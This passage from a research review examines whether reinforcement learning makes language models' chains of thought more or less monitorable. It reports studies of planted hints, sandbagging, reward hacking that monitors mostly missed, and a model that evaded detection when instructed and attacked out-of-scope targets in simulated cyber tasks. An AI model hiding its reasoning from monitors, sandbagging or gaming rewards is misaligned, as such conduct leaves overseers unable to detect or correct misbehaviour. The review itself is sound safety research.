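| All except instruction-following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

These averages cover tests on science, code and general knowledge but not mathematics, so the mathematics row shows how far the effect carried over to other subjects. Most of the gain came early, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported the same pattern in their own training runs. Only the most varied data still produced a sizeable gain after step 300.

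Part of this pattern could come from how the researchers define the two phases. The early gain is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, and the late gain is the change from that best score. Even if a model's true score never changed, picking the best of several noisy early checkpoints would produce an early gain and little or no late gain. But noise should raise the early gain in every row by a similar amount, so it doesn't easily explain why instruction-following data produced almost three times the early gain of science data.

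Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on the science tests. It lowered the score much more on code and on a test of *sandbagging*, in which the prompt gives the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose and the monitor checks whether the chain of thought reveals this.

Instruction-following data helped most consistently when the researchers combined it with other data. The table gives each model's highest average g-mean².

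| Training data | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four kinds together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
| All except instruction-following, then instruction-following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Adding instruction-following data to the mix raised the peak by 0.09 in the larger model and 0.08 in the smaller one. Training on it afterwards (the last row) raised the peak by 0.10 in the larger model and 0.15 in the smaller one. That isn't a fair comparison, because those models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, and no control models were trained on other data for the extra steps. Training only on instruction-following data gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model its lowest peak in the table and made it substantially worse at the tasks.

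Monitorability didn't reliably improve with performance. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju found that monitorability and performance were positively correlated in some subjects and negatively correlated in others, and that the subjects in each group differed between the two models.

### Why the scores rise

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju offer two explanations. One is that RL narrows the range of what a model writes. They measure this with *entropy*, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and find that checkpoints with lower entropy usually have higher g-mean². For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical exam questions, the correlation between entropy and g-mean² was about −0.82. A model's reasoning may be easier for a monitor to read when it follows a few regular patterns.

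The other explanation is that the model attends more to the prompt. In checkpoints with higher g-mean², both the chain and the answer attended more to the original question, and the answer attended less to the chain.

Both explanations rest on correlations between checkpoints of the same training runs. Entropy usually falls during RL, and these scores mostly rose, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Varying the difficulty of the training problems is a better test of the narrowing explanation. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, so hard problems should narrow a weak model's outputs less. After 400 steps on mathematics, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged a g-mean² of 0.39 when trained on easy problems and 0.21 when trained on hard ones. This fits the explanation, although the model trained on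 hard problems also learned less in general.

Longer reasoning during training had a smaller effect in the same direction. Raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average from 0.36 to 0.29, even though the model became slightly more accurate.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found evidence of narrowing. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints of RL on grade-school mathematics. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, but at the start the model could already solve 94.5 per cent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. They also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones by their internal activity. The probe scored 0.93 at the final answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but did little better than chance on the reasoning steps. So in this run, RL changed how the model produced its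 answer much more than how it represented the reasoning. But accuracy rose by only about 3 points, and a longer run might have changed more.

The attention result raises a different concern, that a model may mention more planted hints because it has learned to comment on everything in its prompt. Instruction-following tasks plausibly teach this habit, since the model has to keep track of every requirement. The monitor would also credit the habit, because it is instructed to count a chain that mentions the hint and then checks or justifies it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model discusses the prompt thoroughly but its reasoning has little to do with its answer.

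They conclude from the attention data that the gains did not come from stronger reliance on the chain, but one of their own experiments suggests otherwise for Qwen3-4B. They changed the conclusion at the end of a chain and checked whether the final answer changed to match. On most tasks, Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher g-mean² changed their answers to match more often. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two measures were correlated on mathematics but less consistently on other tasks. Altering the chain tests reliance more directly than measuring attention does, so Qwen3-4B may well have come to rely more on its chain, or at least on the chain's stated conclusion.

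### Lower scores after RL in *RFEval*

Han and colleagues got a less favourable result with their *RFEval* test, which scores how coherently a model follows a flawed argument inserted into its chain of thought. They ran it on public versions of MiMo-7B, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and OLMo-3-7B from different stages of training. The table gives the pass rate and, in brackets, the share of problems that count towards it, which are those where the inserted argument contradicted the model's normal reasoning.

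| Version | MiMo-7B (%) | OLMo-3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 (69) | 65.9 (42) |
| SFT only | 60.1 (74) | 61.4 (70) |
| RL only | 58.7 (54) | Not tested |
| SFT, then RL | 46.3 (72) | 50.9 (73) |

Adding RL after SFT lowered the score by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. In both families, nearly the same share of problems qualified for scoring before and after RL, so a change in which problems qualified is unlikely to explain the drop.

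RL may not be the only cause of OLMo's 10-point drop. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes three stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think: SFT on about 2.3 million chains written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then direct preference optimization (DPO), and finally RL. DPO trains a model to favour one response over the other in each pair. If Han and colleagues used the finished model for their last row, the drop reflects the combined effect of DPO and RL. The similar drop in MiMo-7B makes RL the likelier cause, but two model families are a small sample.

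Han and colleagues blame the reward, which covers correctness and format but not consistency. To support this, they scored outputs from the R1 distillations with a publicly available reward for reasoning in steps. Inconsistent outputs received slightly more reward on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). But in two of the four models the consistent outputs received more, and none of the four had been trained on that reward. The explanation also fits poorly with the RL-only version of MiMo-7B, which was trained with the same kind of reward yet scored within a point of the base model; the damage appeared only when RL followed SFT.

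A lower score can also mean that a model has become better at catching mistakes, since even an openly explained correction fails the test. Scores by subject fit this possibility. On mathematics, where a model can often recompute the answer, MiMo-7B scored 7 per cent after SFT and RL, compared with 34 per cent after RL alone. On legal questions, it scored 86 per cent after SFT and RL and 78 per cent after RL alone. The scores for the different stages don't separate silent corrections from those the chain explained.

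### Whether the model needs its chain

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained models that had never been reasoning models, mainly the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. They trained it separately on each of 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or sorting words, with up to 1,024 tokens for reasoning.

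One of their two measures, *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), tracks how early in the chain the model's answer is settled. They cut the chain after each token $k$ and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer that the model gives after the full chain of $T$ tokens. Then they compare each $p_k$ with the final probability $p_T$:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

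Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its eventual answer a probability of 0.9 throughout, the CIR is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until just before the end and then jumps to 0.9, the CIR is about 0.53 with base-2 logarithms. As in other tests that cut a chain short, a late jump may come only from the sentence that states the conclusion.

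The other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), tests whether a reader can get the same answer from the chain without seeing the question. GPT-4o-mini reads the chain with the explicit answer removed and infers an answer, once with the question and once without. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A low SR means that the chain makes little sense without the question. This is not necessarily serious, because an overseer would normally have the question too.

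After RL, CIR had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. We would expect falls on about half the tasks if RL had no consistent effect, so these counts don't show that RL makes chains less important. More worryingly, CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model had practically settled its answer on those tasks before it began to write.

The model didn't need to reason in writing for many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained more copies of the model to answer without a chain. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote a chain were about 5 points less accurate on average than the copies that didn't. On the other tasks, writing a chain raised accuracy by 18 points. When a model can learn a task without a chain, outcome-based RL does nothing to keep the chain useful. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to answer futoshiki, a number puzzle,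 with a chain that read only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

After RL, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Model size may also matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model. But Yu and colleagues chose the tasks to suit the 3-billion-parameter model, so the difficulty for each model varied with its size.

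A small amount of SFT before RL reversed the decline. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning in these solutions, without the answers, and then ran the same RL. The table gives approximate values at the end of RL.

| Worked solutions used in SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
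| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy improved too, from about 30 per cent without SFT to between 50 and 63 per cent with the larger sets. Both measures continued to rise during RL, so SFT alone doesn't explain the increase. RL apparently strengthens whichever way of solving the task the model already has, such as a usable written method. If the model starts without such a method, RL may develop a shortcut that bypasses the chain.

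This matters for the R1 distillations and the small Qwen3 models, which have had SFT on far more than 512 examples of written reasoning. Results from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, in which RL has to create the habit of reasoning, may not carry over to them.

### Do the studies conflict?

The headline results point in different directions, but the studies tested different models for different properties.

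| Study | Starting point for RL | What the main score measures | Change after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | Distilled models, 1.5B and 4B | Whether a monitor can detect the influence of a planted hint | Usually up, mostly early |
| Han and colleagues | 7B models after SFT | Whether the model follows a flawed argument consistently | Down 10 to 14 points |
| Yu and colleagues | 3B instruction-tuned model | How late in the chain the answer is settled | Mixed; up if SFT came first |

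A single model could produce all three results. Suppose RL makes a model better at physiology and more likely to comment on its prompt. When the prompt includes a professor's wrong opinion about erythropoietin, the model now writes that it will defer to the professor, so its g-mean² rises. When a researcher inserts an argument for the liver into its chain of thought, the model drops the argument without comment and answers "kidney", so its *RFEval* score falls. On harder questions, it has to work through several steps before it can answer, so its CIR is high.

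The results on reliance are harder to reconcile. *RFEval* scores fell after RL, yet Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher g-mean² were more likely to follow a changed conclusion. The position of the change may explain the difference. *RFEval* inserts its argument at the beginning, so the model can still revise its reasoning before answering, and RL may make it more likely to do so. A changed conclusion comes just before the answer, which gives the model less opportunity to revise.

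*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found that models relied more on their reasoning after RL. Its models write their reasoning as a graph of calculations that a program can run, and edits to the graph changed the answer more reliably after SFT and RL than after SFT alone. But on school mathematics problems with redefined operators, Qwen3-4B's written answers often did not follow its graphs. Running the graphs gave the right result 44 per cent of the time, while the written answers were right only 0.2 per cent of the time. The written answers matched the solutions to the original problems 42 per cent of the time, probably because the model had memorized those solutions and gave them regardless of its graph.

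Two further studies use "faithfulness" in other senses. *GRACE* (2026) measures whether each reasoning step is true to the documents in the prompt. RL on task performance alone lowered this score in Qwen3-1.7B from 67.7 to 63.6, and an extra reward for faithful steps prevented the decline. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define the prediction-based score that Lewis-Lim and colleagues use in their 2026 study of training for shorter reasoning. This *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in another model's predictions that an explanation delivers:

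$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the NSG is 0.25. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training for shorter reasoning lowered NSG significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models' answers became less consistent, which no explanation can make up for. Where consistency improved, NSG could rise, as it did by around 20 points in Qwen3-4B on one set of questions about bank customers. Both changes matter to an overseer, but neither shows whether a model's chain of thought mentions a hint it used.

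### When the reward is wrong

All of these experiments rewarded the behaviour that the researchers wanted. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, deliberately rewarded something else. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, which are larger than the other models in these experiments, though all three are mixture-of-experts models. For each task they trained one copy with the correct reward and another with a flawed one:

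- *Length.* The prompt sets a word limit, but the flawed reward goes to responses that exceed it.
- *Judging.* The model scores two responses that people had rated equal, but the flawed reward goes to scores that favour the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- *Coding.* The prompt asks for a working program, but the flawed reward goes to programs that pass some tests and fail others.

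A monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the prompt and the chain of thought but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. The table shows averages across the three models. "Hacking" means producing behaviour that only the flawed reward favours.

| Task | Hacking with correct reward (%) | Hacking with flawed reward (%) | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 100 | 0.21 |
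| Judging | 0 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Coding | 14 | 62 | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacking outputs. On the length task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote responses up to three times the limit. On coding, some chains shrank to phrases like "Output code", and scores varied greatly between repeated runs. A stronger monitor helped on length and coding but not on judging, where the chains rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

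The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. The experiment shows that monitorability was low once the model began hacking, but there was no high starting score for it to fall from, because a monitor can't detect hacking before the model has learned to hack. An overseer who could see the outputs would also easily catch some of the hacking by counting words or running more tests.

Still, hint tests miss this kind of influence, because the reward caused the behaviour by changing the weights and never appeared in the prompt. If RL raises g-mean² mainly by making models discuss their prompts, that improvement won't help with behaviour the models learned from RL.

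The problem did not depend on a conflict between the prompt and the reward either. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average g-mean² on the length task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. GPT-OSS-120B did better without the limit because it listed many topics to cover, which let the monitor predict that the response would be long.

Putting the cause into the prompt did help. Yan and Hewitt had a language model compare high- and low-reward outputs and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the RL with this description in half of the prompts, and trained the model to produce the same reasoning without it. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18 to 85 per cent on average, and in some chains of thought the model stated outright that it should write a faulty program. But the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained with the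 correct reward, especially on the judging task.

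## Do frontier training runs show the same trend?

Frontier training runs show the same trend only partly. In the runs that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2025, faithfulness or monitorability rose early and then levelled off, as it usually did in the small models. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI has not yet established why.

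### Anthropic's experiment

The details of Anthropic's 2025 training experiment given here come from later papers that cite it. According to Young, outcome-based RL produced only "modest and plateauing improvements" in faithfulness. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's results together, as an early gain that often gave way to a plateau or a decline, so it doesn't show whether faithfulness ever declined in Anthropic's experiment.

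A plateau in disclosure is reassuring only if disclosure levels off at a high rate. The released version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed about 25 per cent of the hints it followed. Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the model in full, but whatever RL it used evidently didn't bring disclosure close to 100 per cent.

The experiment also covered *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Young reports that when RL taught models to use hints this way, they disclosed it less than 2 per cent of the time. This shows that RL can teach a model to exploit a hint without teaching it to mention the hint. Young also takes it as a sign that outcome-based training actively separates what a model does from what it writes, but the figure alone doesn't show that, because disclosure might have been just as rare before training. Similarly, when Yan and Hewitt's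 models were trained with flawed rewards, a monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the outputs that exploited the flaw.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

More is public about OpenAI's runs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarizes a study called *Monitoring Monitorability*, which uses 13 evaluations with 24 test environments between them. The evaluations are of three types:

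- *Intervention* evaluations change something in the prompt, and the monitor has to tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. Hint tests belong here.
- *Process* evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a few theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which one the model took.
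- *Outcome-property* evaluations concern something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning.

This covers much more than a hint test. Some of the tasks involve bias, flattery or cheating, while others are ordinary problems where the model doesn't misbehave. The ordinary problems would still be usable if models stopped misbehaving when tested, but OpenAI doesn't know how well results on them predict failures that matter.

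In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and outputs. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether the chain shows that the model is telling a user what they want to hear. This is consistent with the hint tests, in which models often failed to disclose that they had deferred to someone's opinion.

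OpenAI had several reasons to expect that RL might make chains of thought harder to monitor. A limit on time or tokens encourages a model to write less. Training can also discourage lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-reward answers, even if nothing grades the reasoning itself. Finally, randomness in RL updates could make the chain drift from readable text for no purpose.

In two frontier RL runs, however, monitorability rose during the first steps and then changed little. OpenAI concluded that RL at the scale used then did not materially degrade monitorability, but warned that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs might give different results.

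Some declines in monitorability apparently don't show up in the average. On tasks where the models could get by with less reasoning, such as GPQA questions with a hint that gives away the answer, the chains got shorter over training and monitorability fell. These questions are close to the standard hint test, so monitorability may have fared worse on the part of the suite most like the small-model experiments than on the suite as a whole.

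Monitorability also improved when models reasoned for longer. A longer chain gives a monitor more to find but also more chances for a false alarm. Because g-mean² penalizes false alarms, the extra text must have been informative.

OpenAI learned still more from its models by asking a follow-up question after the answer, such as whether they had meaningfully used the hint. This helped most when the model had first reasoned only briefly. The model's reasoning before its follow-up reply was more useful to the monitor than the reply alone, much as Young's keyword search found mentions of hints far more often in chains than in answers. These results are preliminary because OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

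### A smaller model that thinks for longer

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models with pretraining compute spanning two orders of magnitude, then trained each with RL on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran every model at several levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. It measured capability as the average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME and programming problems from Codeforces.

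OpenAI compared the models at equal capability to separate the effect of model size from that of question difficulty. A smaller model at high reasoning effort could match a larger one at low effort, and the smaller model's chain of thought was easier to monitor.

In an example with invented numbers, a large model at low effort solves 60 per cent of the problems with a g-mean² of 0.50, and its operator has computing power to spare. The operator could raise the large model's effort, reaching 64 per cent and 0.55, or use the same amount of computing power to run a smaller model at high effort, reaching 61 per cent and 0.70. Choosing the smaller model gives up 3 percentage points of capability for a chain of thought that is much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls this kind of loss a *monitorability tax*. The smaller model may also take longer to finish, which the study doesn't count.

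OpenAI had expected something like this, because a larger model does more computation per token and so can do more reasoning without writing it down. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the smaller model has to reason for longer to match the larger one, and longer chains are easier to monitor anyway. The cause doesn't matter to an operator choosing between the two models, but it does matter to anyone who wants to infer that small models are more transparent in general.

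The size curve is also best treated as approximate. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend, perhaps by chance. The capability tests resemble the tasks used in RL, so switching to a smaller model might reduce capability more on unfamiliar work than these tests show.

### A decline that turned out to be noise

On one of OpenAI's tests, which covers sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers), monitorability appeared to fall late in a frontier training run. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise.

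Late in the run, the intervention's average effect approached zero, so the model had largely stopped sandbagging. The older method still kept every question where the effect was positive by chance. The wrong answers on these questions were mostly ordinary mistakes, and often differed from the wrong answer the prompt had suggested. The score therefore penalized the monitor for not finding a plan to fail when there was none.

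The effect, $\widehat{TE}$, is how much more often the behaviour appears with the intervention than without it. The new filter keeps a question only if this is large compared with its standard error, $\widehat{SE}$:

$$\widehat{TE} > 1.96\,\widehat{SE}$$

The team applies this rule to 18 runs with the intervention and 18 without, which it reserves for selecting questions. If the behaviour appears in 9 of the runs with the intervention and 3 of those without, the effect is 0.33 against a threshold of 0.29, and the team keeps the question. If it appears in 4 of the runs without the intervention instead of 3, the effect is 0.28 against a threshold of 0.30, and the team drops the question. The filter is therefore strict enough to discard some real effects of moderate size, so the scores mostly describe questions where the intervention had a strong influence.

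From about step 600 of the run, the share of sandbagging questions that passed was below OpenAI's minimum of 10 per cent for reporting a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability was maintained, because the test can no longer measure it at those steps. The correction also affects the claim in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that longer training can lead to a regression, because the paper cites OpenAI's study for it and appeared two months before the correction.

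Guan and colleagues released the filter, the scoring code and most of the datasets, leaving out some that contain private or restricted data. They also committed OpenAI to reporting monitorability in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models and added results to the existing cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and that its chains of thought are less likely to contain incriminating information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability substantial. Monitorability may not have been high before, since the GPT-5.6 models rarely disclosed hints in the thirty-model replication, although that test could use only summaries of their reasoning.

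A "full-context" monitor sees the prompt, the chain of thought, the actions and the outputs. Even with this access, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, according to the passage of the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Shorter outputs therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Much of OpenAI's concern comes from adversarial tests, in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection and the model sometimes succeeded. But in the system card, OpenAI also reports lower scores on the standard evaluations, which included no such instruction. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that a model can carry out without written reasoning.

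Astra's chains still contain useful information. The UK AI Security Institute gave the model simulated cybersecurity tasks in which it could attack targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, every chain included reasoning about scope, although the model often attacked those targets anyway. OpenAI also found that the share of chains that discussed how the model would be graded or monitored rose slightly during training. This increase is harder to interpret, because the model may be reasoning about grading more often or just writing down more of its reasoning.

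*Controllability* is how far a model can control what appears in its own chain of thought. The more control it has, the weaker the chain is as evidence of what drove its behaviour. According to the card, Astra's controllability was significantly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's and rose particularly during RL, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the chains by grading them.

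OpenAI is also quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not responsible. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would follow OpenAI and take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Their alarm was not necessarily because the technique had made Astra itself harder to monitor.

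A more likely cause is that Astra needs written reasoning less. It could still do many more tasks than its predecessors when OpenAI prevented it from reasoning before it answered. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Across OpenAI's tests, this ability and controllability rose together. The explanation fits the results on model size, in which larger models had more capacity to reason internally, but the evidence for it so far is correlational.

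Astra's decline doesn't contradict OpenAI's findings from its two earlier RL runs, because it appears between finished models, which differ in more than the amount of RL. But those findings are now a poor basis for expecting the same result from the next run. OpenAI warns that similar declines in future generations would soon make it significantly less confident that it can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour.

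The decline also complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have been less able to detect its misbehaviour. OpenAI responds that highly destructive actions are usually obvious from the actions alone. This is plausible for actions like disabling a safeguard, but less convincing for sandbagging, because a deliberate failure looks the same as an honest mistake if the monitor sees only the actions.

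### Comparing the curves

The early gain is the best-supported similarity between small and frontier runs. The small models' average g-mean² rose early with every kind of training data. Some of that rise could have been noise, but OpenAI also reported an early rise in two much larger runs, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

The gains may still have different causes. The small models had already learned to write long chains of thought before RL began, so they can't have improved merely by picking up the habit. A frontier model that started RL with less practice could have improved that way. OpenAI hasn't published the checkpoints its runs started from.

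The later parts of the curves agree less well. The small models kept improving noticeably only on the most varied data. Frontier training data is probably at least as varied, so if frontier models followed the same pattern, OpenAI's curves should have kept rising, but they stayed roughly flat. Comparing step counts may be misleading, however, since one step of a frontier run can involve far more examples than one step on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

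Length seems to have opposite effects on monitorability in the two studies. OpenAI's models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* ended up harder to monitor when training allowed it longer responses. The paper suggests that the looser limit encouraged rambling and redundant chains. Both findings could hold for the same model, because OpenAI varied how long trained models reasoned when tested, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* varied the response limit during training.

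Task difficulty also affected small and frontier models differently. The small models were easier to monitor on easier tasks. Their monitorability scores fell as logic puzzles got larger, and were lower on GPQA than on the science questions in MMLU. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju suspect that a model that can't solve a problem falls back on the hint without explaining how it used the hint. In the frontier runs, monitorability declined on tasks that needed little reasoning. Monitorability may therefore be highest on problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps. Those problems are fairly easy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and hard for a frontier model. If so, tests on small models in this size range could hardly have predicted a change like Astra's, because these models can do so little without a chain of thought.

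The scores themselves can't be compared directly, because the tests and the scoring differ as well as the models.

| | Small-model runs | OpenAI's frontier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Distilled models, 1.5B and 4B | Unpublished |
| Training data | Mathematics, code, science and instruction-following, separately or mixed | Unpublished |
| What the monitor must detect | Planted hints, flattery, sandbagging | The same kinds of influence, plus solution methods and properties of the output |
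| g-mean² on hint tests | Plain product of the two rates | Adjusted for answers that the hint didn't cause |
| Minimum for reporting a score | The intervention changes at least 5% of cases | At least 10% of questions show a positive effect |

The studies also used different monitors. The small-model researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors generally scored higher on the same model's chains of thought. A g-mean² of 0.6 in one study could therefore correspond to quite a different value in the other.

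Researchers could remove the differences in testing by running OpenAI's released evaluations on checkpoints from a small RL run. OpenAI has already run them on one small distilled model, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so they can be used on models of that size. The small and frontier runs would still differ in training data and starting checkpoint.
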